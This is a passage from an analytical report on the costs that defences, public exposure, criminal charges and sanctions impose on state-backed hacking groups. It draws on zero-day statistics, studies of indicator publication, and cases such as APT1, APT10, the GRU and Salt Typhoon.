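Better defences can push these counts up. Several of the phone attacks that researchers found in 2025 needed three or more flaws each, and every flaw was counted separately. Researchers also recovered more complete sets of flaws that year, where they had sometimes found only one. The rise in phone zero-days from nine to 15 may therefore reflect better-protected phones and more thorough research as much as more attacks. Browser zero-days, by contrast, fell below 10% of the total after several years of heavy attacks. Charrier and colleagues think safer browsers explain some of this, but also that attackers have become better at hiding.

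The count for network equipment is probably too low, because most devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and firewalls, can't run the software that detects intruders on a laptop. Attackers used 14 zero-days against these devices in 2025. Chinese groups favour them, so the table probably understates those groups' activity.

Mandiant's figures on how long intruders stay have a similar problem. The median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. It was 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a digest of the report, so detection has clearly improved since 2015. But the medians cover only intruders who were eventually found, so a spy who is still inside doesn't count. When investigators find an old intrusion, the median rises even though detection has got better. Mandiant (2026) attributes the latest rise largely to long-running espionage and to North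 Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities.

In espionage cases alone, intruders stayed hidden for a median of 122 days. Some who used the BRICKSTORM malware stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered such an intrusion, they no longer had records of how it began. The general improvement since 2015 may therefore have done little to make it harder for the most patient state groups to stay hidden.

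### Did the hackers move?

If attacks on phones and browsers fell while attacks through network equipment, stolen passwords, suppliers and the tools already installed on a victim's computers rose, that alone would not show that safer phones and browsers pushed state hackers to switch. The same attackers would have to be behind both trends, and they would have to have switched because phones and browsers got harder to attack, rather than because the new targets were attractive anyway.

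Network equipment is the best example of a shift in targets. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 were in edge devices and security appliances. Business products made up 48% of all zero-days that year, up from 46% in 2024 and 37% in 2023. The number of business zero-days was about 36 in both 2023 and 2024, so their share rose between those years only because attackers used fewer zero-days against everything else. The number did rise in 2025, but attacks on phones also increased. Microsoft, Google and Apple have some of the largest security budgets, yet their products still had 44 of the 90 zero-days, according to SecurityWeek's *Google* (2026). So attackers as a whole added network equipment to their targets without giving up the old ones.

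It is fair to say that the Chinese groups that concentrate on equipment such as firewalls moved there, but only partly because phones and browsers became harder to attack. A firewall sits where all the traffic passes, has high privileges on the network and is usually not monitored. Spies would want access to it even if browsers were as weak as they were ten years ago. Detection software probably gave the groups another reason to avoid laptops.

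Browsers offer a clearer case of displacement. Modern browsers run web pages in a sandbox, which limits what a malicious page can reach. Charrier and colleagues examined the sandbox escapes that attackers used in 2025 and found that none relied on a flaw in the sandbox itself, although several earlier ones had. The attackers went through the operating system or the graphics chip instead. Attackers of Samsung phones used an even cheaper method. They sent a photograph that exploited one flaw in Samsung's image-reading software, which ran without a sandbox and lacked several standard protections. This gave them every photo and video on the phone without the expense of taking full control of it.

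The evidence on stolen passwords is weaker, at least for states. Email phishing fell from 22% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while phishing by telephone reached 11%. Kutscher credits automated email filters for part of this. The callers often persuade a company's help desk to reset an account, which gets round the extra login checks. The shift from email to telephone is clear, but Mandiant's figures mix states with criminals, and the groups that Kutscher links to these calls are criminal. Exploiting flaws has been the most common way in for six years, at 32% in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) notes that these percentages cover only cases where investigators could identify the way in. They will therefore tend to leave out the stealthiest intruders. i-Soon apparently bought logins on the black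 market, and its staff discussed the rising price of access to the FBI's networks, but nothing in the chats suggests that better software drove them to it.

State hackers target suppliers because one break-in can lead to many others. Kutscher describes attackers who break into a company that sells online software, steal the digital keys it holds for its customers, and use them to get into the customers' accounts. Chinese operators using BRICKSTORM broke into technology companies and went after intellectual property, potentially including source code, perhaps as part of a longer-term plan to find new flaws in those companies' products. If so, they were responding to the higher price of flaws by investing in a cheaper way to find them. Chinese groups also seem to share their tools faster than before, which spreads the cost of each tool.

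Using the victim's own tools also saves money. Espionage groups that have broken into a router can turn on its built-in traffic recording and read passwords as they pass through, without touching the computers that defenders monitor. The groups spend less on building tools as well as on hiding them, so an attacker trying to save money would do this anyway. The risk of detection gives them another reason, since a built-in feature is much harder to spot than a foreign program.

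North Korea is the only country in Google's data whose groups could appear to have been *stopped*. Google attributed five zero-days to them in 2024 and none in 2025. However, more than half of the 2025 zero-days have no known user, and Mandiant found many North Koreans that year who had got into companies by being hired. Nobody has shown that this is connected to the fall in attributed zero-days, but a fake job application is much cheaper than a zero-day. The data don't clearly show that Chinese groups *slowed*. Google attributed 12, five and ten zero-days to them over three years, which is not a steady decline, and the changes may reflect Google's detection as much as the groups' activity.

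### When the attacker can't pick another target

A spy who fails to get into a minister's phone can often read the same messages on a server or router, but a saboteur who wants to damage a particular factory has fewer alternatives and needs engineers as well as hackers. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) uses Stuxnet to test the common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, and concludes that this advantage shrinks when the target is physical infrastructure.

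Smythe cites Slayton's article for an estimate that Stuxnet cost the United States $300 million over six years of research, development and use. Smythe adds that it shut down 984 centrifuges, about 30% of Iran's capacity, and that Iran partly made up for the loss by running the others harder. Langner estimated the development cost at only about $10 million. Much of the difference may come from what each estimate covers, since Slayton thinks the great expense was intelligence about the plant. Langner's figure makes it much less certain that the attack cost more than the defence.

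The software flaws were a small part of Stuxnet's cost on either estimate. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin suggested in a talk that each of its four zero-days might have sold for $100,000 (Bellovin, in *The Economics of Cyberwar*). Together that is 4% of Langner's total and little more than 0.1% of Slayton's. Making the flaws ten times as expensive would have added $3.6 million, which wouldn't have troubled the attackers much. Keeping the details of the plant secret would have raised their costs far more. Langner still thinks Stuxnet was a bargain compared with an air strike, in which losing a single fighter jet would have cost around $30 million. A defender who raised the price enough might therefore have led the attackers to bomb the plant instead.

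In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Valeriano (2017) welcomed Slayton's challenge to the idea that attack is easy, but objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and that she gave no good reason for choosing it. The operation was enormous, and Natanz was an isolated plant that Iran could protect quite cheaply. In Smythe's figures, only 40 of 272 recorded operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 significantly degraded or sabotaged anything, which suggests that such attacks are unusual. The rest were spying and disruption, which Smythe accepts are cheap for the attacker.

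In *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, Huntley and Shives give reasons to think attack is cheaper than defence. Finding a flaw may cost attackers and defenders the same, but the defender must then patch every vulnerable network, which probably costs more than exploiting one of them, and many users install patches late or never. They also cite the RAND researcher Martin Libicki, who judged in 2009 that offsetting each extra dollar spent on attack took far more than a dollar of defence. This is compatible with Slayton's finding about Stuxnet, because Libicki was considering the cost of restoring security across all the US military's networks, while Slayton was considering the cost of sabotaging one well-guarded plant.

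In her International Security policy brief, Slayton blames most failures of defence on poor management rather than on any built-in advantage for attackers. Defenders have full access to their own systems, can look for flaws before anyone else does and can keep their software up to date. Kutscher similarly found that the vast majority of successful intrusions Mandiant saw in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures. Most victims therefore took far fewer resources to attack than Natanz did.

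## Public exposure of hacking groups and their tools

Security firms and governments publish indicators of compromise (IOCs), such as the internet addresses of an attacker's servers or the fingerprints of its malware, so that other defenders can block them. The hackers then have to replace what was blocked. Publication raises C, because rebuilding takes time and money, and lowers p on every network that uses the list. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has posted foreign hackers' malware on VirusTotal, a public file-scanning site, partly to impose costs on the states behind it (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu et al., *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, 2025).

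### The pyramid of pain

How much a group has to rebuild depends on what the publisher reveals. In 2013 the security specialist David Bianco ranked the traces hackers leave by how hard each is to replace, and called the ranking the pyramid of pain.

| Level, from the bottom up | What it is | What the attacker must do once defenders block it |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Fingerprints calculated from a file's contents | Change any part of the file |
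| Internet addresses | The numbers that identify the attacker's servers | Rent another server or use an anonymising service |
| Domain names | The names that point to those servers | Register new ones |
| Network and host artefacts | Patterns that a tool leaves in traffic or on a computer | Alter the tool |
| Tools | Malware and other software | Write, buy or adapt another |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | How the group works, from the first email to the theft | Learn to work differently |

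Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* warns that hashes change so easily that they may not be worth tracking. In *Summiting the Pyramid*, Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) repeat the rule Bianco drew from his ranking: the higher up the pyramid a defender can detect attackers, the greater the burden on the attackers. But indicators from the bottom three levels are also the easiest to collect and share automatically, and attackers can treat them as disposable. Bouwman and colleagues cite research on spam in which criminals used 66% of their abusive addresses for a single day.

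### A billion sightings

Bouwman and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested whether attackers abandon their servers and files when someone publishes them. They took the indicator feeds of two leading threat-intelligence vendors, both unnamed, and a partner organisation searched for those indicators in traffic records from several government networks, covering September 2023 to September 2024. One vendor published 12 million indicators in that time and the other 224 million. Because the partner had kept its old records, it could find indicators in use before the vendors published them, which earlier researchers had not done systematically. The team counted 1.04 billion matches, or sightings, within 50 days before or after publication.

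More than 98% of the indicators never appeared on the networks. About 248,000 did, but 81% of those were last seen before publication, so attackers had apparently already stopped using them. Activity peaked around 30 days before the vendor published. Only 1.2% of the indicators seen on the networks first appeared after publication, when a customer could have caught the attacker from the start. Nearly all of the indicators seen came from one vendor. The other vendor published mostly hashes, which network monitors seldom see because most traffic is encrypted, and only 893 of its indicators were seen.

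The 81% also depends on how far back the researchers looked. When they counted only ten days either side of publication, about two-thirds of the sighted indicators appeared on or after the publication day. A window that short leaves out indicators that attackers had stopped using weeks earlier. With 100 days either side, the result is close to the 50-day result.

To isolate the effect of publication, Bouwman and colleagues fitted a panel regression, a statistical model that follows many items over time. They had about 25 million observations, one for each indicator on each day, and recorded only whether there was a sighting. In simplified form, the model is

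chance of a sighting = indicator's own level + effect of the date + β × (1 if already published, otherwise 0)

The first term controls for an indicator's fixed traits, such as its type. The second controls for anything that affected all indicators on the same date. The remaining term, β, is the change in the daily chance of a sighting after publication, which the model estimates at −3.2 percentage points. A simpler model without the first two terms estimates a fall of 16 points, so these controls remove most of the apparent drop. The main model explains only 8.2% of the variance (8.1% in the regression table).

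Even the 3.2 points may overstate the effect of publication. Sightings were already falling weeks earlier, and the model compares the days before publication with the days after, so its estimate can include that existing decline. Bouwman and colleagues say they can't show causation.

They offer two interpretations. The first is that publication usually comes too late to harm the attacker directly. The second is that attackers move to new servers early because they expect someone to expose the old ones eventually. The threat of exposure would then burden attackers all the time, which would benefit everyone, including organisations that never buy a threat intelligence feed. The data fit both. Attackers also have ordinary reasons to drop a server after a few weeks, such as having finished the job. Vendors could learn more by publishing some indicators at random and withholding others, but this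 would leave customers exposed. Even that experiment wouldn't show how attackers would behave if nobody published anything, which is what the second interpretation depends on.

The study is weaker evidence about state hackers than its setting suggests. The researchers assume that spies are the main attackers of government networks, but the vendors had labelled only 0.21% of the sighted indicators by motive, and 516 of those belonged to criminals and 16 to spies. Some sightings were probably harmless traffic. The feeds also went to paying customers, so an attacker might not have known about them but would be more likely to notice a front-page report.

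### What APT1 did next

Mandiant published the first major report of that kind on 18 February 2013. It described a group Mandiant called APT1, which had broken into nearly 150 organisations over seven years. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's name for patient hackers who usually work for a state. Mandiant (2013) traced the group to four large networks in Shanghai, linked it to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, and exposed three of its operators' online identities. It also released more than 3,000 indicators and described over 40 families of malware, so the report covered every level of the pyramid.

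The group reacted within a day. According to Essner's (2014) Mandiant presentation, *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World*, the group's operators took domains out of use, changed registration details and removed their tools from victims' computers. They also planted new backdoors, so they were already trying to regain access.

According to Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a study by master's students, APT1 stopped its intrusions for 33 days, resumed them at a reduced level on 25 March and was back to normal on 22 July, 153 days after the report. SiliconANGLE's *China’s APT groups can’t stop hacking US* (2014) gives Mandiant's figure as 160 days. About three months after the report, the group was at roughly 70% of its earlier capacity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mandiant*. If activity climbed steadily from nothing on day 33 to 70%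 on day 90 and then to normal on day 153, APT1 lost about 80 days of work, a small slowdown for a group that had been active for more than seven years.

Some of the pause may have been due to Chinese New Year, because the report came out just after the holiday, when these hackers were usually quiet. But Mandiant compared 2013 with the three previous years and concluded that APT1 and APT12, another Chinese group, had both come back later than usual. APT12 had been exposed that January for hacking the New York Times and took 150 days to recover.

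Observers also disagreed about how much APT1 had changed. Mandiant found that it had stopped using the vast majority of the exposed servers and domains, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s APT1 Changing Tactics, Rebuilding*. But SecurityWeek's *China’s APT1 Still Operating Same Modus Operandi* describes how researchers at the security company Cyber Squared found the same tactics as before, two months after the report. Both findings can be right, because servers are near the bottom of the pyramid and tactics are at the top. In March 2014 researchers also found APT1 activity on domains that had been public since as early as 2011, which the hackers had no need to replace because their victims weren't blocking them.

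Essner adds that APT1 changed only what Mandiant had disclosed, not the traces the firm had kept back. This is a serious argument against publishing everything, because publishing an indicator forces the attacker to replace it, and defenders can then no longer use it to spot the attacker. Essner's slides list harder detection as one consequence of public disclosure. Holding some indicators back lets defenders see what the group does next, but organisations that don't have them stay exposed.

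Mandiant's accounts of the other Chinese groups conflict. In May 2013 it reported no significant change in the more than 20 others it knew of. A year later, Essner's slides said that all of them had acted in coordination after the report and had since returned to normal. If the first account is right, the report slowed one Chinese group and had no significant effect on more than 20 others.

### Eight groups after exposure

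The Columbia SIPA students wrote their study for the bank Standard Chartered and looked at eight groups, most of them working for states. They counted only disclosures from the upper half of the pyramid and those that named individual hackers. For each group they built a timeline of attacks and disclosures from public sources, looked for pauses, and asked experts in government and industry whether the pauses were real. The last column of this table sorts their findings into the four outcomes.

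| Group | Working for | Response to exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT1 | Chinese army | 153 days to recover, then no recognisable activity after US criminal charges in 2014 | Slowed, then apparently stopped |
| APT10 | Chinese security ministry | Pauses for retooling in 2013 and 2017, then silence after US charges in 2018 | Slowed, then apparently stopped |
| APT28 | Russian military intelligence | About three months' pause after US charges in 2018 | Slowed |
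| APT29 | Russian intelligence | No clear pause | Unchanged |
| APT33 | Probably an Iranian proxy | A new campaign every few months regardless | Unchanged |
| APT34 | Probably an Iranian proxy | Eight to ten weeks' pause after a large leak about the group | Slowed |
| APT38 | North Korean intelligence | Carried on | Unchanged |
| Cobalt | Itself (criminals) | Carried on, since reports came out after each operation had ended | Unchanged |

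No report by a private company had a lasting effect on any of the groups. APT29 used news of its own exposure as bait in emails to new victims. The students thought APT1 had suffered more than most because it relied on malware it had written itself, which is slow to rebuild, and because nobody had published such a report before.

A well-organised exposure led the hacking group APT10 to pause its operations in 2017, but it was back to normal after seven to ten weeks. The group had been breaking into companies that run other companies' computer systems, and the accounting firm PwC and the defence company BAE Systems published a report on the campaign. PwC gave the victims and security firms advance notice so they could force the hackers out of many networks at once.

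Reports generally stopped having serious effects from about 2014, because many groups had started to develop new tools continuously instead of waiting for the old ones to be exposed. A 2013 report disrupted APT10, but reports in 2015 and 2016 did little. The students see this as a reason to doubt exposure, since the groups that carried on all became more capable. The pattern also fits Bouwman and colleagues' second interpretation, that constant rebuilding is itself the burden. Programmers who are replacing tools have less time for other work, but some of the new tools will be better than the old ones.

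More recent cases look much the same. Symantec's researchers found in 2024 that the Chinese group Daggerfly had updated its malware after exposure and kept spying "with minimal disruption", according to The Record's *China-linked Daggerfly hackers update their toolset, likely after exposure*. In August 2023 the security company Sophos blocked the custom tools of Chinese intruders it calls Cluster Charlie. The intruders returned by the end of September, partly using free, publicly available software, as Sophos' *Crimson Palace* reports.

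The students admit most of the Columbia study's limits. They could see only publicly reported activity, and they chose famous groups, with no unexposed ones for comparison.

### Did the people stop?

The two apparent successes both involve Chinese groups whose recognisable activity ended after criminal charges. The students thought it "highly unlikely" that APT1's people and resources had disbanded. China has several mature hacking units, and APT1 had attacked so many industries that another unit could take over its targets without attracting attention. The Chinese military was also reorganising its hackers at about that time, so some of the group might have changed jobs even without the American charges.

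The students wrote that nobody had publicly reported APT10's activity by April 2020, but there is direct evidence that the group was active then. Symantec's *Japan-Linked Organizations Targeted in Long-Running and Sophisticated Attack Campaign* attributes to APT10 an operation that had been running since at least October 2019, with victims linked to Japan in as many as 17 regions. Symantec's *Cicada* describes a later campaign that was still active in February 2022 and had spread to the United States, Israel and India, among others.

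APT10's signature backdoor, ANEL, disappeared around the end of 2018, and researchers believed that the group had abandoned it. In 2024 a group called MirrorFace used ANEL against a diplomatic institute in Central Europe. The version number had gone from 5.5.0 to 5.5.4, which suggests that someone had resumed work on it. MirrorFace has been active since at least 2019, so it may have started just as APT10 seemed to disappear. ESET's *Operation AkaiRyū* now classes MirrorFace as a subgroup of APT10, as does MITRE ATT&CK's *MirrorFace* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking groups. If they are right, APT10 did not disband and at most moved its operations.

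### How attribution works

Analysts usually start attribution by comparing intrusions at different victims and grouping those with features that unrelated attackers would be unlikely to share, such as custom malware, an odd way of disguising code or a common server. Each group of intrusions is probably the work of one attacker, not yet identified. Analysts then look for evidence that ties the group to a place and an employer. For APT1, Essner lists technical data from over 140 intrusions, the operators' domain registration details, Chinese government and military documents, and information about China Telecom.

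Each step of attribution can go wrong, and the errors compound. An analyst who is 90% sure that a group carried out an intrusion, and 90% sure that the group works for a certain ministry, should be only about 81% sure that the ministry was behind it. Symantec had "medium confidence" in its case against APT10, which rested partly on an unusual function name and similar ways of disguising code. Those clues are fairly distinctive, but the attackers also used QuasarRAT, an open-source program that anyone can download. Governments can sometimes do better because their intelligence agencies have powers that companies lack, although they may be slow to declassify what they find.

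Naming a state doesn't block an attack, but it can embarrass the government responsible and give other governments grounds for charges or sanctions. Its effect on C depends on whether the government minds. The Columbia SIPA students, drawing partly on interviews, thought China did mind, because it wants to look like a safe place to invest. Russia may enjoy the publicity, Iran can deny responsibility for its proxies, and North Korea has little left to lose. This would explain why the Chinese groups reacted most, though two groups are too few to establish a national pattern.

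Shared tools make attribution harder. ESET treated similar targets and code, along with the use of ANEL, as evidence that MirrorFace belonged to APT10. But two separate groups with the same supplier could produce much of the same evidence, and the security company Trend Micro still called the link only a possibility when ESET published. Sophos found Cluster Charlie using techniques it had previously seen from other clusters. Publicly available software is even less helpful for attribution, since anyone can use it.

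AI-written code would probably weaken the same kind of evidence. If several groups ask similar models for the same kind of program, the results may resemble one another regardless of who asked. A group could also have a model rewrite its old malware to remove the habits that analysts recognise. It would be harder to disguise what the group steals and for whom, or to stop an operator from registering a domain carelessly. A group that uses a commercial model also leaves records with the company that runs it.

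Easy rewriting of tools would also change the pyramid of pain. Tools are near the top because replacing them has taken skilled programmers and a lot of time. If a model can produce a working substitute in an afternoon, exposing a backdoor will disrupt a group little more than exposing a server does now, and publishers will have to reveal how the group works to cause it much trouble.

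## Criminal charges and sanctions

American officials have preferred to name individual hackers because people can't change their names as easily as a group can change its name and rebuild its malware, according to former officials who spoke to RUSI's Cyber Sanctions Taskforce. The taskforce brought together officials, researchers and security companies in September 2025. Criminal charges and sanctions give the naming legal force. They can deprive someone of travel, money or liberty, but how much that matters to a state depends heavily on who that person is.

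### Who pays

A criminal charge lets the police arrest someone. American prosecutors must first persuade a judge or grand jury that there is probable cause, and must be ready to prove the case in open court, so a charge usually comes with much more evidence than a press statement does. A government can impose sanctions without a trial. It freezes any property the target has within its reach, forbids its own citizens and companies to deal with the target, and often bans the target from entering the country.

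An intelligence officer in Moscow or Beijing usually has no property in the West and no plans to go there, so criminal charges and sanctions do little harm. Officers who work abroad are the exception. In April 2018 the Dutch caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, who had come to spy on the Wi-Fi of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Dutch expelled them, probably because the US Justice Department had no sealed charges ready (Hinck and Maurer, 2020, *Persistent Enforcement*). Naming officers can also expose their colleagues. After governments published the names of several GRU hackers, the investigative group Bellingcat used them to find a vehicle registration list that appeared to identify 305 GRU staff. A service can't easily send people abroad under cover once their names are public, which harms the state.

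Contractors have more to lose than officers. They may want foreign clients, holidays abroad or a career outside government, and they can turn the work down. The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, so a charged contractor could be arrested and extradited while travelling.

Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and web-hosting companies may have the most to lose, because dealing with a sanctioned person can cut them off from Western customers and finance. They may therefore stop serving a hacker whom police cannot arrest. The government behind the hacking is harmed only indirectly, if its contractors quit, its suppliers charge more or its reputation suffers. Sanctions on its wider economy would harm it far more, but countries rarely impose them over hacking.

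### The American charges to 2019

Hinck and Maurer counted 24 US cases that alleged, or gave reason to suspect, that a foreign state was behind hacking or online influence operations. The cases covered 93 foreign nationals, and police had arrested about 6% of them (five or six people).

| Country | Cases | Arrests that Hinck and Maurer name | Serving officers among those charged? |
|---|---|---|---|
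| China | 7 | Su Bin, who worked at a small aerospace firm, and Yu Pingan, accused of hacking three companies | Yes |
| Iran | 7 | Nima Golestaneh, who helped steal a US engineering firm's software | No |
| Russia | 6 | Karim Baratov, a criminal who helped Russian intelligence hack Yahoo | Yes |
| Syria | 3 | Peter Romar, of a pro-government hacking group | No |
| North Korea | 1 | None | No |

None of the five people in the table was a serving officer. President Obama pardoned Golestaneh during the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, so he did not stay in custody.

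Maurer and Hinck (2019), in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, separate long-term deterrence from operational disruption. They conclude that charges don't harm governments enough to deter them from hacking. Disruption is a more modest aim. An arrest removes a skilled person, a contractor who has lost anonymity may stop taking the work, and the rest have to put more effort into hiding. They see the most promise in charging contractors, but they concede that nobody has followed up in detail on the many charged hackers who stayed abroad, and that governments may keep evidence of disruption secret.

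Hinck and Maurer compare charging state hackers to fighting organised crime, where the police keep reducing criminals' gains without expecting to end them. They also expect diminishing returns, since a government that sees charges coming will allow for them in its plans. They cite a study of Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. A government may likewise come to see an indictment as an accepted consequence of a hacking campaign. An officer whom the US has charged has already lost the chance to travel, so a second indictment adds almost nothing to C, the attacker's cost.

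### Russia

In 2017 the GRU's Unit 74455 released NotPetya, a worm that did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. The US Treasury sanctioned the GRU and six of its officials in March 2018 in response to the worm and Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Justice Department charged GRU officers in July and October that year. Unit 74455 attacked media companies and government websites in Georgia in 2018 and 2019, and in October 2020 the Justice Department charged six of the unit's officers.

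Just Security's *The Latest GRU Indictment*, published that month, called the charges a "failed exercise in deterrence", noting that the US had already charged one of the six, Anatoliy Kovalev, over the 2016 election. His case is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because his alleged part in hacking a French presidential campaign dates from 2017, a year before his first indictment. The attacks in Georgia are better evidence, since they continued well after the sanctions. They did far less damage than NotPetya, which could be a sign of restraint, but NotPetya also hit Russian companies, so the GRU had other reasons not to repeat it. For the unit's hacking as a whole, the outcome is *unchanged*.

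Just Security also argued that indictments help the GRU hide. An outside investigator worked out that the FBI had almost certainly found the officers' photographs with a Russian face-search site, so the GRU now knows to remove such pictures. Hinck and Maurer accept this risk but think showing some evidence can be worthwhile because it dispels doubts about who was responsible.

The response to SolarWinds, the Russian spying campaign that spread through a software supplier, was broader. In April 2021 the US blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, expelled ten diplomats and sanctioned six Russian technology companies. The same package, which also covered election interference, barred American banks from buying new rouble bonds directly from the Russian state. Microsoft reported that October that the same hackers had targeted more than 140 cloud resellers and service providers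 since May and had got into as many as 14. In January 2024 it disclosed that they had been reading its senior executives' email. The hackers continued spying as before, and although they had partly changed their method, they would have had to do that anyway once SolarWinds became public.

Harsher punishment for spying is unlikely. In *Beyond Denial*, Siebens and Pytlak (2025) think punishment can deter hacking if governments set clear limits and enforce them. But they note that states avoid severe penalties for espionage because they don't want to face the same penalties for their own spying.

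In July 2025, Britain sanctioned 18 GRU officers and three GRU units, including Unit 74455. Later that year, the group that had attacked Ukraine's power grid a decade earlier struck energy sites in Poland. The US identifies that group as Unit 74455. If that attribution is right, the early outcome is also *unchanged*. In 2026, Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, found no public evidence that sanctions, indictments and disruption together had changed Russia's reliance on hired and volunteer hackers.

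Legal action may have deterred some volunteers in pro-Russian hacking groups. In December 2025 the US charged Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian accused of working with two such groups. Prosecutors say the GRU founded and funded one of them, which damaged the controls of drinking-water systems in several US states. Another country had extradited her, and she is now on trial. Chatham House thinks the case plausibly makes opportunistic helpers more nervous. European police also sent legal warnings to supporters of the other group, NoName057(16), and believe some of the less committed ones left, though nobody has verified how many. New groups have kept appearing, and Russia still has people willing to do the work.

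### China

American charges against Chinese army hackers in 2014 helped bring about the 2015 agreement on commercial spying. Later cases mostly concern contractors. In November 2017 prosecutors unsealed charges against three employees of Boyusec, the company behind APT3, for stealing from Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the technology company Trimble. The prosecutors didn't accuse the Chinese state, and Hinck and Maurer say this gave Beijing room to deny involvement. Boyusec disbanded a month later. Researchers had already linked the company to China's Ministry of State Security that May, so the charges may only have completed a collapse that this exposure began. Chinese theft of trade secrets continued after Boyusec closed, and by early 2018 American researchers were reporting an increase.

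In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a company it accused of direct involvement in Salt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign that broke into American telephone companies. It also sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker it linked to a break-in at the Treasury. The campaign continued after the sanctions. Canadian and American officials later reported that Salt Typhoon had compromised three devices at a Canadian telecoms company in mid-February, about a month after the sanctions. In August, agencies from 13 countries named Juxinhe and two other Chinese companies as suppliers to the campaign. With at least three suppliers, China's services could lose one and still continue the campaign.

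The US charged eight employees of i-Soon and two Chinese police officers in March 2025, and Britain sanctioned the company that December. A leak of i-Soon's files had already exposed its staff, prices and customers a year before the charges, so it would be hard to attribute any later fall in its business to either government's action. Most of its customers were Chinese government bureaus, and American and British sanctions don't stop them from paying it.

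Companies that sell abroad are easier to hurt than individual officers. After the US sanctioned the Russian security firm Positive Technologies in its response to SolarWinds, the firm lost its place in a Microsoft programme that gives security companies early notice of software flaws. That is a serious loss for a security firm, though it kept growing in Russia. The effect can be greater on a company accused of receiving stolen secrets. In 2018, in a case that didn't involve hacking, the US charged the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua with conspiring to steal semiconductor designs, and the Commerce Department cut off its supply of American components. Losing those parts hurts a manufacturer that depends on them far more than a travel ban hurts an officer. Threatening the companies that would use stolen technology lowers the value of the theft to the state, V, whereas charging hackers only adds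 to C.

The US has often held back from measures like this. When the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers in December 2018 over APT10's break-ins at IT providers, it also wanted sanctions on several companies, but the Treasury objected that they would escalate the trade war. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Washington had shelved sanctions on the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade truce. Measures that would do serious harm to China also tend to harm the US, and Chinese officials can see that.

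### Whether shame is a cost

Criminal charges might deter even hackers who will never stand trial. *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, studies "bare" indictments, which the US brings against people in countries that have no extradition treaty with it. Using cases from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, it argues that being labelled a criminal outcast can itself be a punishment. Hackers who want status lose it, and for thrill-seekers the stigma can outweigh the fun. The indictments tend not to deter people who hack for money, because they still have the money. The dissertation acknowledges that nobody has rigorously proved that the indictments reduce attacks.

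North Korea's thefts fit this account, and so does the finding that Chinese groups reacted more to exposure than others did. Russia's behavior is harder to reconcile with it. RUSI's participants said that Russia sometimes praises the officers whom the US sanctions, so an American indictment may raise an officer's standing at home. Shame can also provoke governments to attack. The GRU targeted the OPCW while it was investigating the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Britain, and hacked anti-doping agencies while they were investigating Russian athletes. Hinck and Maurer conclude that shame pushed Russia to hack the investigators. The argument is most plausible for a hacker who cares about foreign opinion, perhaps one who hopes to work abroad, and who also has the most to fear from an arrest.

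### Making a network toxic

RUSI's taskforce had more hope for measures that work through the businesses hackers depend on. One participant used the word "toxification" for the aim of making hostile operations less rewarding and more costly. RUSI also uses the idea to describe what happens when governments publicly name a hacker and others become unwilling to deal with them. A hosting company or cryptocurrency exchange that wants Western customers drops the hacker. The hacker then faces what this report calls friction, having to find a replacement that is probably more expensive, less reliable or easier to trace.

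The taskforce found that the effects varied widely. Asset freezes and travel bans are unlikely to deter intelligence officers, while exchanges, technology suppliers and data brokers are more vulnerable. Sanctions had restricted Iranian hackers' access to Western technology and finance. The taskforce's strongest example of toxification was LockBit, a criminal group that rented out ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Its customers lost trust in it after governments exposed and sanctioned its members. But police had also seized its servers, so sanctions were not the only cause, and LockBit depended on customers in a way that the GRU does not.

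The evidence for these findings is thin because they come largely from unattributed remarks at a single meeting, alongside official documents and earlier research. Some participants were current or former officials from governments that impose sanctions, and may be inclined to view sanctions favorably. RUSI says there is little consistent data on whether sanctions freeze assets or reduce hacking.

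European governments have imposed few cyber sanctions, so there is little evidence on whether they deter hackers. In *Cyber sanctions*, a European Policy Centre paper, Lausberg (2026) counts 17 people and four organisations on the EU's list since 2019. Britain has listed about 82 people and 13 organisations since 2020. All 27 EU members must agree to a sanction, and some won't share the intelligence that would persuade the others. The EU did not sanction the Russian officers behind the 2020 attacks on Estonia until 2025, when their superiors had little reason to connect the penalty with the attacks. Lausberg also finds that the EU has mostly listed individual hackers rather than the businesses that help them.

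In November 2025, Britain and its allies sanctioned Media Land, a Russian "bulletproof" host, a company that rents out servers and ignores complaints about what its customers do with them. Such a host already serves customers whom respectable companies turn away, so bad publicity may not hurt it much, but losing payment services or its connections to other networks could.

### North Korea and the value of stolen money

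Going after intermediaries should work best against North Korea, because its hackers steal cryptocurrency and need help to turn it into cash. RUSI's participants said that sanctions and seizures had made cashing out "far more difficult". But a year later, North Korean hackers carried out the largest theft on record.

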